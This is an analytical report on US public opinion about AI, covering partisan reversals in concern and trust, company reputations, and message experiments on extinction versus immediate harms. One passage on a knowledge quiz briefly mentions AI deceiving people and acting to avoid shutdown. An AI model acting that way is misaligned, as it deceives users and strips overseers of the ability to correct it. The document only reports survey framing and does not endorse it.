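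Everyday worry has very likely grown since then, mainly about work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Annenberg's survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June. People who fear for their own wages have a reason to think about AI often, whereas the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll may include many who had not thought about human survival before they were asked.

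No survey here asked the same people both how likely they think extinction is and how often they think about it, so the Quinnipiac figure supports the fairly modest conclusion that most Americans don't find the idea absurd. That is still useful to a campaigner who has heard the idea called absurd for years, but a politician deciding what to talk about would learn more from the questions on jobs.

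### How the parties changed places

Pew's question about concern and excitement is the best record of change, because Pew has asked it every year since 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since, at 51%, 50% and 52%. The lasting rise therefore took place between the surveys of December 2022 and early August 2023. The earlier survey had a sample of 11,004 people (Pew Research Center, 2023) and the later one 11,201 (Pew Research Center, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 2023), so chance cannot explain the 14-point jump.

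A change of wording can't explain the jump in concern either. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". According to the footnote in Pew Research Center (2026), which lists the results for each year, only the 2021 survey used that wording. The result barely changed when Pew dropped that wording, and the jump came a year later.

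Those eight months included the spread of ChatGPT, the open letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The survey cannot separate their effects, and people may simply have tried a chatbot and disliked it. Over the next three years, warnings became more prominent, but the total on this question did not rise.

Although the total stayed flat, the party that had been more concerned became the less concerned one. The table gives the percentage of each party who were more concerned than excited, in the years with party figures. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

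| Pew survey | Republicans | Democrats | Whole public | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45 | 31 | 37 | 14, Republicans higher |
| July–August 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 | 13, Republicans higher |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 1, Democrats higher |
| June 2026 | 49 | 56 | 52 | 7, Democrats higher |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. Republican concern then fell by 10 points while Democratic concern rose by 10. The national figure did not show this shift because the two changes cancelled each other out.

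The 2025 result drew much attention as a rare case of agreement between the parties. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, called it a shift from previous years and noted that the parties still differed widely on whom to trust with regulation. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025) said the parties had reached a consensus, although it also reported that they had been moving in opposite directions. With another year of data, the parties' levels of concern seem to have matched only briefly as they moved in those directions.

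The 7-point gap in 2026 is probably real but could be as small as 3 points. Pew questioned 3,488 people that June, and each party makes up a little under half of such a sample. A rough calculation that allows for weighting gives the gap a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction. The change since 2025 is barely larger than chance could easily produce, but the swing since 2023, from 13 points one way to 7 points the other, is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

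Party cues are an obvious explanation for the reversal. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration promised to deregulate AI and championed the companies building it. Such cues would be expected to make Republicans less concerned and Democrats more concerned, and both changes occurred. The events of September 2026, including the president's campaign against warnings from inside the AI companies, cannot have caused the reversal, because Pew finished this survey in June.

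Besides party cues, changes in who supports each party could explain the shift. Pew's figures compare the parties from year to year and do not show whether individuals changed their minds, so some worried people may have left the Republicans and some enthusiasts may have joined them. Age may also matter. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Those changes are larger than the changes in either party. Young adults tend to lean Democratic and people in their fifties lean slightly Republican, so part of the apparent change between parties may be a change between generations, or the reverse. Separating the two would require data on how concern changed among young Republicans and older Democrats.

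### Concern is not the same as support for regulation

The party gap on AI varies from question to question. The next table sets Pew's seven-point gap beside results for other questions from late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society, top two of five answers (Eom and colleagues) | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, in Roser) | 56 | 49 | 7 |
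| Support a formal review of the most advanced models before release (AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram) | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Worried about AI taking jobs in the household (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Star) | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| Worried about own job or hours, employed people only (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77 | 53 | 24 |

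Party supporters hardly differ on whether AI is risky in general. They differ more on whether it threatens their own work, and most on whether the government has done enough. The rows come from different pollsters with different samples, so a few points mean little, but gaps ranging from 2 to 24 points vary too widely for that to be the explanation.

The largest gap probably overstates the disagreement about regulation. Annenberg asked its question in February and March 2026, when a Republican was president, so people who answered that "the government has done too little" were partly judging that government. A Republican who wants strict rules but approves of Trump has reason to answer "about the right amount", while a Democrat with no firm views on AI has reason to answer "too little". The gap might well narrow under a Democratic president even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

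The AI Policy Institute avoided this by asking about something the government might do in future. Its poll of 1,007 likely voters found majorities in both parties for a formal review of the most advanced models before their wide release, and the gap between the parties was half the size of Annenberg's. This result should also be read with caution, because the institute favours stricter regulation and its question mentioned no cost or delay, which makes the proposal easy to support. The poll began eight days after Trump signed an order on 2 June asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review. Some Republicans may have taken the order as a sign that reviews were acceptable.

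In 2021 Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats by 14 points, but they were also more wary of regulating it. NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022) reported that when Pew asked people their greater worry about government regulation of AI, an average of 61% of Republicans said it would go too far, while an average of 64% of Democrats said it would not go far enough. Republicans who disliked facial recognition and algorithms that flag false news may have disliked federal regulators more.

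Two years later, when Pew asked about generative AI, which produces text and images, the share who feared excessive regulation was down to 39% among Republicans and a quarter among Democrats, according to Governing (2023). Because the question covered a different subject, the drop is not a clean measure of changing opinion, but it suggests that Republicans were less protective of chatbots than of the older technologies.

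Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats and are now less worried, but at each of these points they have been more reluctant to regulate it. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among the state legislators they surveyed. Anyone warning Republicans about AI therefore has to persuade them both that it is dangerous and that a government agency is the right remedy. Republicans have at times needed less persuading than Democrats about the danger, but they are harder to persuade about the remedy.

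Opinion also varies greatly with people's own expectations of AI. In Annenberg's survey, 83% of those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who thought it would be very positive. That 40-point difference is much larger than the party gap, although the 43% figure is rough because it comes from fewer than a hundred people.

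Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled various issues better. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. This gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. In both parties, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6 or 7% on immigration. So when a question names two politicians, most partisans already favour their own side's politician on AI, though a sizeable minority do not. Annenberg's researchers think many voters are still waiting to see what the parties offer.

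Press coverage can make the parties look closer than surveys show. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported that Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little "in roughly equal measure", and that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". The survey it described found a 24-point gap, 77% against 53%. A majority of each party does want more regulation, which is unusual in American politics.

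### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which is not typical. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a Pew survey of 37 countries in which concern was especially widespread in richer ones. An earlier Pew survey, from spring 2025, asked the question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. About half of adults in Italy, Australia and the United States were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

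South Korea is rich and uses a lot of technology, so wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the difference may be linguistic, since the words for "concerned" and "excited" may not be equally strong in Korean and English. Even so, the gap between Americans and South Koreans, about 34 points, is nearly five times the party gap that Pew found in the United States a year later. Explaining American opinion only in terms of Trump and the Democrats leaves out whatever makes Italians just as worried and South Koreans much less worried.

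### Issue polarisation, sorting or neither

On Pew's question, the middle group shrank from 45% in 2021 to 37% in 2026, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Issue polarisation would also be expected to shrink the middle group, but here the public moved towards concern rather than splitting into two camps.

The Wisconsin survey is more informative because Eom and colleagues publish the full distribution of answers. Asked how beneficial AI would be for society, half of the respondents chose the middle of five answers. The rest split almost evenly, with 17% and 18% on either side of the middle and 8% and 7% at the two ends. On risk, the middle answer was again the most common, but more people chose the risky side than the safe side. Neither question produced the two peaks that would be expected from a polarised public.

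Democrats and Republicans had nearly the same spread of views. Among Democrats, 15% thought the risk to society low, 37% moderate and 49% high. Among Republicans, the figures were 16%, 37% and 47%. Views differed more by age. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% thought the risk high, compared with 44% of those over 65.

Eom and colleagues conclude that AI is "not a polarized issue", and their data on general risk support this. But they may understate the division over the most advanced systems. Their questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and music recommendations, so respondents may have been judging those rather than a system that escapes human control. The respondents came from a commercial web panel, so the cautions about opt-in samples probably apply. The parties also differed more on federal funding for AI research, which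 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported.

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly in 2026. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), they asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for identifying groups of people who answer many questions in similar ways. For instance, someone who expects lower prices may also expect AI to make workers more productive.

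The researchers found four sets of beliefs, ranging from people who expect AI to benefit workers and consumers to people who see it as a threat to both. These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who felt threatened preferred measures to slow or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some uses. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through retraining or financial support. The beliefs also correlated with existing political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the divisions.

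This is evidence of sorting more than of issue polarisation. Latent class analysis divides people into groups even when their opinions vary gradually, so finding four groups does not establish that there are four distinct camps, let alone two hostile ones. A single survey also cannot show that the alignment with party is growing. Dolan's account gives no figure for the strength of that alignment, which could be anything from a mild tendency to a sharp divide. The study does suggest a plausible way for the parties to move further apart. If one party promised to protect existing jobs and another promised to retrain people, each would find voters whose beliefs about AI already suit the offer.

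The Wisconsin and Public Opinion Quarterly results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Party affiliation barely predicts whether Americans think AI is risky. It is more predictive of their views on who will lose from AI and what the government should do, because those questions involve issues the parties disputed long before AI. The gaps of 12 to 24 points on jobs and regulation fit this reading.

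These surveys show no sign of issue polarisation over AI, but they do show early signs of sorting. On general concern the sorting is slight. The gap between the parties was twice as large in 2021 as in 2026, and the other party was then the more concerned one. The trend is a better reason to expect more sorting, since Democrats and Republicans have moved steadily in opposite directions since 2023. Later polls do not settle whether this has continued. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026, but this was an opt-in poll with a different question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that worry about the speed of development crossed party lines.

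## Surveys of trust: whom people believe on AI

The partisan gap in trust has reversed, as has the gap in concern. In 2024 Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats that the federal government could regulate AI effectively, but by 2026 Democrats were more doubtful. Such results need careful reading because pollsters use "trust" to mean several things. They may ask whether people expect an institution to act responsibly, whether they believe what a speaker says about risk, or which party they want to handle the issue. The same person could expect OpenAI to behave recklessly, believe its chief executive's warnings about AI, and still prefer the Republicans in order to keep the United States ahead of China.

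### Confidence in government and companies

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which lists every answer, shows that only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and only 8% in companies.

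The wording strongly affects these levels. When Pew asked a different sample in March 2025 whether they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, 44% said a lot or some. In February 2026 only 25% had at least some confidence in "the U.S. government". Most of the difference probably comes from the question, because the share was already only 29% in August 2024, when Pew used the same wording as in 2026, though opinion may also have worsened between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. People may think of courts, states and universities when they hear "the U.S.", and of Washington when they hear "government".

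Comparisons over time are safer because Pew worded both of its confidence questions the same way in 2024 and 2026. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Whole public | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70 | 54 | 62 | 16, Republicans higher |
| | 2026 | 61 | 74 | 67 | 13, Democrats higher |
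| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 1, Republicans higher |
| | 2026 | 53 | 65 | 59 | 12, Democrats higher |

Distrust of companies did not change at all nationally, but only because the two parties moved apart by similar amounts.

Other pollsters also find little trust, though their results differ on whom people trust least. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures trust as the share of respondents who say an institution or person can be trusted to use AI responsibly, minus the share who say they cannot. The federal government scored −28, worse than social media platforms (−23) and AI companies (−14). Only friends, family members and the respondents themselves had positive scores. The question is about the government as a user of AI, which may make respondents think of surveillance.

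The government does much better on questions about who should have authority. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of the respondents, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still think it should have the final say, so low confidence in the government is poor evidence that the public wants it to leave AI alone.

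### Why the parties changed places

Democrats may have lost confidence in the government's handling of AI because they came to distrust AI itself or because they distrust the people now in office. Joe Biden was president when Pew asked in August 2024, and Donald Trump was president in February 2026.

The share of Democrats who doubted the government rose by 20 points, while the share who doubted the companies that make AI rose by 6. A general turn against AI should have raised both by about the same amount, so something specific to the government must account for most of the change. Among Republicans, doubt fell by 9 points for the government and 7 for companies, so a warmer view of AI could explain more of their shift. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Trump has championed the companies, and feelings about him may affect how people see them.

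Answers to questions that do not mention AI show the same reversal. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that between May 2024 and September 2025, the share of Democrats who trust Washington to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 35% to 9%, while the share of Republicans rose from 11% to 26%. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than their opponents have. Democrats would therefore probably have become more doubtful about federal regulation of AI even if they had never thought about AI.

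In Pew's March 2025 survey, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous or developing too fast for any regulator to handle should distrust both. Three months later, the parties were almost equally concerned about AI, so different levels of worry are unlikely to explain why they trusted different regulators.

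Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe trusted the United States more, and the EU less, to regulate AI, according to IT-Online's report on Pew's international survey.

Views of AI also matter. The same survey, reported in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), found that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece the difference was 35 points. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most of the countries. Both explanations therefore hold for differences between people at a single moment, but who holds office better explains the American reversal, because the presidency changed hands and Democrats' views of AI shifted much less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans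 expected AI to affect the country badly, a gap about half the size of Pew's 13-point gap in confidence in the government.

The change of president explains why the parties swapped places on trust in government, but not why trust is so low in both. Even with their own party in power, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government on AI. Gallup found that independents' trust in government was closer to that of the party out of power in both 2024 and 2025, which suggests that most Americans will distrust the government whichever party is in power.

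Republicans' trust in the government to regulate AI may also have fallen since Pew's survey. The Daily Beast reported a June 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of Republicans did not trust the federal government, up from 48% a year earlier, and trust in the government on AI may follow trust in government generally. A firmer test will come when a Democrat next becomes president. If the parties then switched places again on trust while their views of AI stayed the same, the switch would be hard to attribute to the technology.

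### The reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. The gap between the parties had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

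Party politics may still have affected views of Anthropic despite these figures. The poll first included the company in 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If Republicans would otherwise have favoured Anthropic as they favour OpenAI, the dispute could have erased a lead of about 12 points and left the parties level. Alternatively, people may know too little about the company to take sides. In Pew's February survey, 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

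The Washington Times also wrote that Democrats "have almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That cannot be right for Anthropic, which could not have ranked 15th with a 1-point gap between the parties if Democrats thought badly of it.

People can think well of a company without accepting its word on danger. Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

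### Which party people trust on AI

In a New York Times/Siena poll published in mid-September 2026, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, acknowledges that this lead is within the margin of error, so "edge" is too strong. Responses differed widely by gender and age. Republicans led by 14 points among men but trailed by 6 among women. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

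The parties nearly tied on AI, but Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. Some voters who preferred Democrats on those issues must not have preferred them on AI, which fits the finding that many people are waiting to hear what the parties offer.

Other polls from 2026 give different winners, or none:

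- NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they trusted neither party to deal adequately with the issues AI will create.
- Fox News found voters closely divided in the spring.
- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters questioned between 16 and 20 September.
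- Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from early October, gave Democrats a small advantage, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

Opinion may have moved towards Democrats during September, when the president was attacking AI companies' warnings. But these polls used different samples and questions, and neither party had a secure lead.

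Party preference is also a poor guide to what people want done about AI. In Annenberg's survey, majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the party promising less regulation was level with its opponents in September. Respondents may take "handling" AI to mean restraining companies, protecting jobs or staying ahead of China.

### Scientists, executives and independent experts

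The most careful research on people who speak about AI concerns scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses Annenberg surveys of 1,538 to 1,716 adults from a probability panel. Respondents rated AI scientists, climate scientists or scientists in general on 13 points, such as competence and whether they share the respondent's values. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

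| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Liberals' lead over conservatives, all 13 points | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences. Someone who rates them poorly because they create things that go wrong already agrees with part of the warnings about AI, so low trust in the profession can go together with belief in the danger.

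Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI science had not yet become politicised. Their last survey took place in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, so it does not cover any changes since then. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a later survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party.

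"AI scientists" could mean professors who study risk or engineers at OpenAI, and people seem to distinguish between them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning for limits on advanced AI, describes a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. For guidance on AI safety, respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. These results are consistent with Annenberg's if people trust academic AI researchers more than other voices on AI but less than scientists in other fields.

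The survey also sorted people by how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among the most knowledgeable quarter, 26% trusted no one. The least knowledgeable group trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. A high score may partly measure whether someone has accepted what safety researchers say, because the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The results therefore don't establish that people stop believing companies once they understand AI.

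Evidence on trust in technology executives mostly concerns their conduct rather than their claims about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of voters did not trust these executives to regulate AI. Those voters may still believe executives who call AI dangerous, just as a smoker may distrust a tobacco company's promises but believe its admission that cigarettes kill.

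Verasight comes closer to measuring belief, because it asked about motives. 43% of respondents thought the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and a third did not know enough to say. Accelerationists' suspicion of regulatory capture is evidently also common among people who want strict regulation.

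### What low trust means for warnings and reassurances

Distrust weakens both warnings and reassurances, as an invented example can show. Two people each think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and they wait to hear whether its maker will issue a warning or call it safe. Both expect the company to warn 60% of the time if the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the trusting listener expects a false alarm 10% of the time, while the distrustful one expects one 50% of the time, reasoning that warnings make a product sound powerful or bring rules that hamper rivals.

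| Estimated chance that the model is dangerous | Before | After a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting listener | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Distrustful listener | 20% | 23% | 17% |

Distrustful listeners hardly change their views in either direction, so where trust is low, public opinion should mostly stay where it is. Americans are already far more often concerned about AI than excited, so low trust is a bigger problem for a company trying to calm the public than for a campaigner who only wants it to stay wary. A campaigner who wants to turn general unease into belief in a specific catastrophe has the same difficulty as the company. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the people most opposed to developing advanced AI under current conditions were also the most likely to trust no one.

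Many people seem to want checks on AI so that they don't have to take anyone's word. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies publish safety test results, the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the government block a risky one. The public would also have to trust the reviewers. Bryson Gillette's respondents preferred international scientific organisations to decide how companies develop advanced AI. National regulators came second and the companies themselves fourth. Given the record of trust in Washington, a review board appointed by the president would probably lose the confidence of one party at each change of government.

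## Experiments on the message: catastrophe, immediate harms and benefits

Surveys can show that people worry about AI, but they are poor at showing which messages made them worry. Experiments are better at this because researchers decide at random who reads which message. Apart from chance, the groups should then differ only in what they have read, so the message probably caused any clear difference in their answers. The main experiments on AI messages used mostly American participants and measured their opinions within minutes of reading.

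### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who put immediate harms first believe that talk of catastrophe distracts from those harms. In June 2023, a few weeks after AI developers signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, as *Big bang, low bar* reports in a reply.

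The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms may be about readers or about institutions. Someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone might find a biased hiring program too trivial to worry about. A government with limited time might hold a summit on runaway AI and leave discrimination for later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the institutional version as the claim that talk of extinction has effects, such as more hype and investment, which distract from the harm AI does today. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and would also explain why people began talking about extinction. But it grants that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

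Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. To keep the style the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

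In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up probability and severity, so they later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines.

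| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
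| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear to be supported even if no headline had any effect.

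If talk of extinction distracted readers from immediate harms, the seven estimates for those harms should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The negative one, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, is the result distraction would most naturally produce, since almost anything looks small beside extinction. The larger third experiment did not repeat it. A rough calculation from the unadjusted p-value puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 there is unlikely. The difference may have a cause other than chance, since half of the participants in the second experiment were British and each participant rated only one statement of each type.

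The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in platform. Relying on volunteers is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because every group contains the same sort of volunteer. A bigger limitation is that the table compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software to make room for it, and its readers then miss a story that might have worried them. The experiments show that extinction headlines do not reduce people's existing concern about immediate harms, but they did not test what happens when one kind of story replaces the other for months.

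An experiment with five headlines also cannot show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

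Hoes and Gilardi's other main conclusion, that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, is less well supported. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction, but they rated the impact of both about equally, and none of the three questions asked how worried they were. Someone who thinks extinction improbable may still worry about it more than about deepfakes. When announcing the paper on social media, Hoes contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to that phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals would have made Hoes less likely to find that talk of extinction is harmless.

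### Articles about benefits and risks

An experiment conducted in May 2024 and published the following year in *Science Communication* used whole articles rather than headlines. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an opt-in panel matched to the census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some people then read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, others read a 405-word one about its risks, and a control group went straight to the questions. Both articles covered the same everyday subjects, including jobs, health care, policing and schools. For example, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write.

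| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |
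| Science creates new problems rather than overcoming them | no clear effect | +0.22 |

The researchers also measured support for developing AI further. The published text gives the same two figures for this as for the view that benefits outweigh risks, which could be a coincidence or a mistake.

The negative article had at least twice the effect of the positive one on every question. It changed what people expected from AI far more than it changed their views on regulation, perhaps because many already thought regulation important. This fits the surveys, in which people's concern about AI often did not match their support for government action. The negative article also made readers more doubtful about science, which campaigners who rely on scientists' warnings may not want.

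These effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group read no article, so its impatient members stayed in the sample. Comparing the two articles with each other largely avoids this problem. Readers of the positive article ended up 1.2 points more hopeful about AI's effects than readers of the negative one, a fifth of the scale's length.

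An earlier experiment found much less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), funded by the Charles Koch Foundation, surveyed 1,936 Americans from a probability panel in March 2020. It tested two one-sentence messages. The "social progress" message reported that some people say AI can make life safer and better and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" message reported the view that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Participants were randomly assigned to read one message, both or neither. The researchers combined answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning AI altogether, into a score for support from 0 to 4.

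Average support was 2.59 after the progress message and 2.41 after the Pandora's box message. Neither differed clearly from the 2.50 average among people who read no message. The 0.18-point gap between the two messages was statistically significant but small, at less than 5% of the scale. On the nearest equivalent question in 2024, about support for developing AI further, the gap between the two articles was about 15% of the scale. This gap may have been larger because a long article full of examples gives readers more to think about than a sentence does. Opinions may also have become easier to influence once ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test this.

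Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, which had no effect by themselves but a slight effect in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress message came with pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box message came with pictures of Skynet and Ultron, AIs that kill people in films.

People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither. The differences are too small to show that the messages cancelled each other out. But most people in a public debate hear more than one side, so one-sided articles probably have smaller effects outside an experiment.

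### Message tests for campaigns

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to advise people who campaign on AI risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

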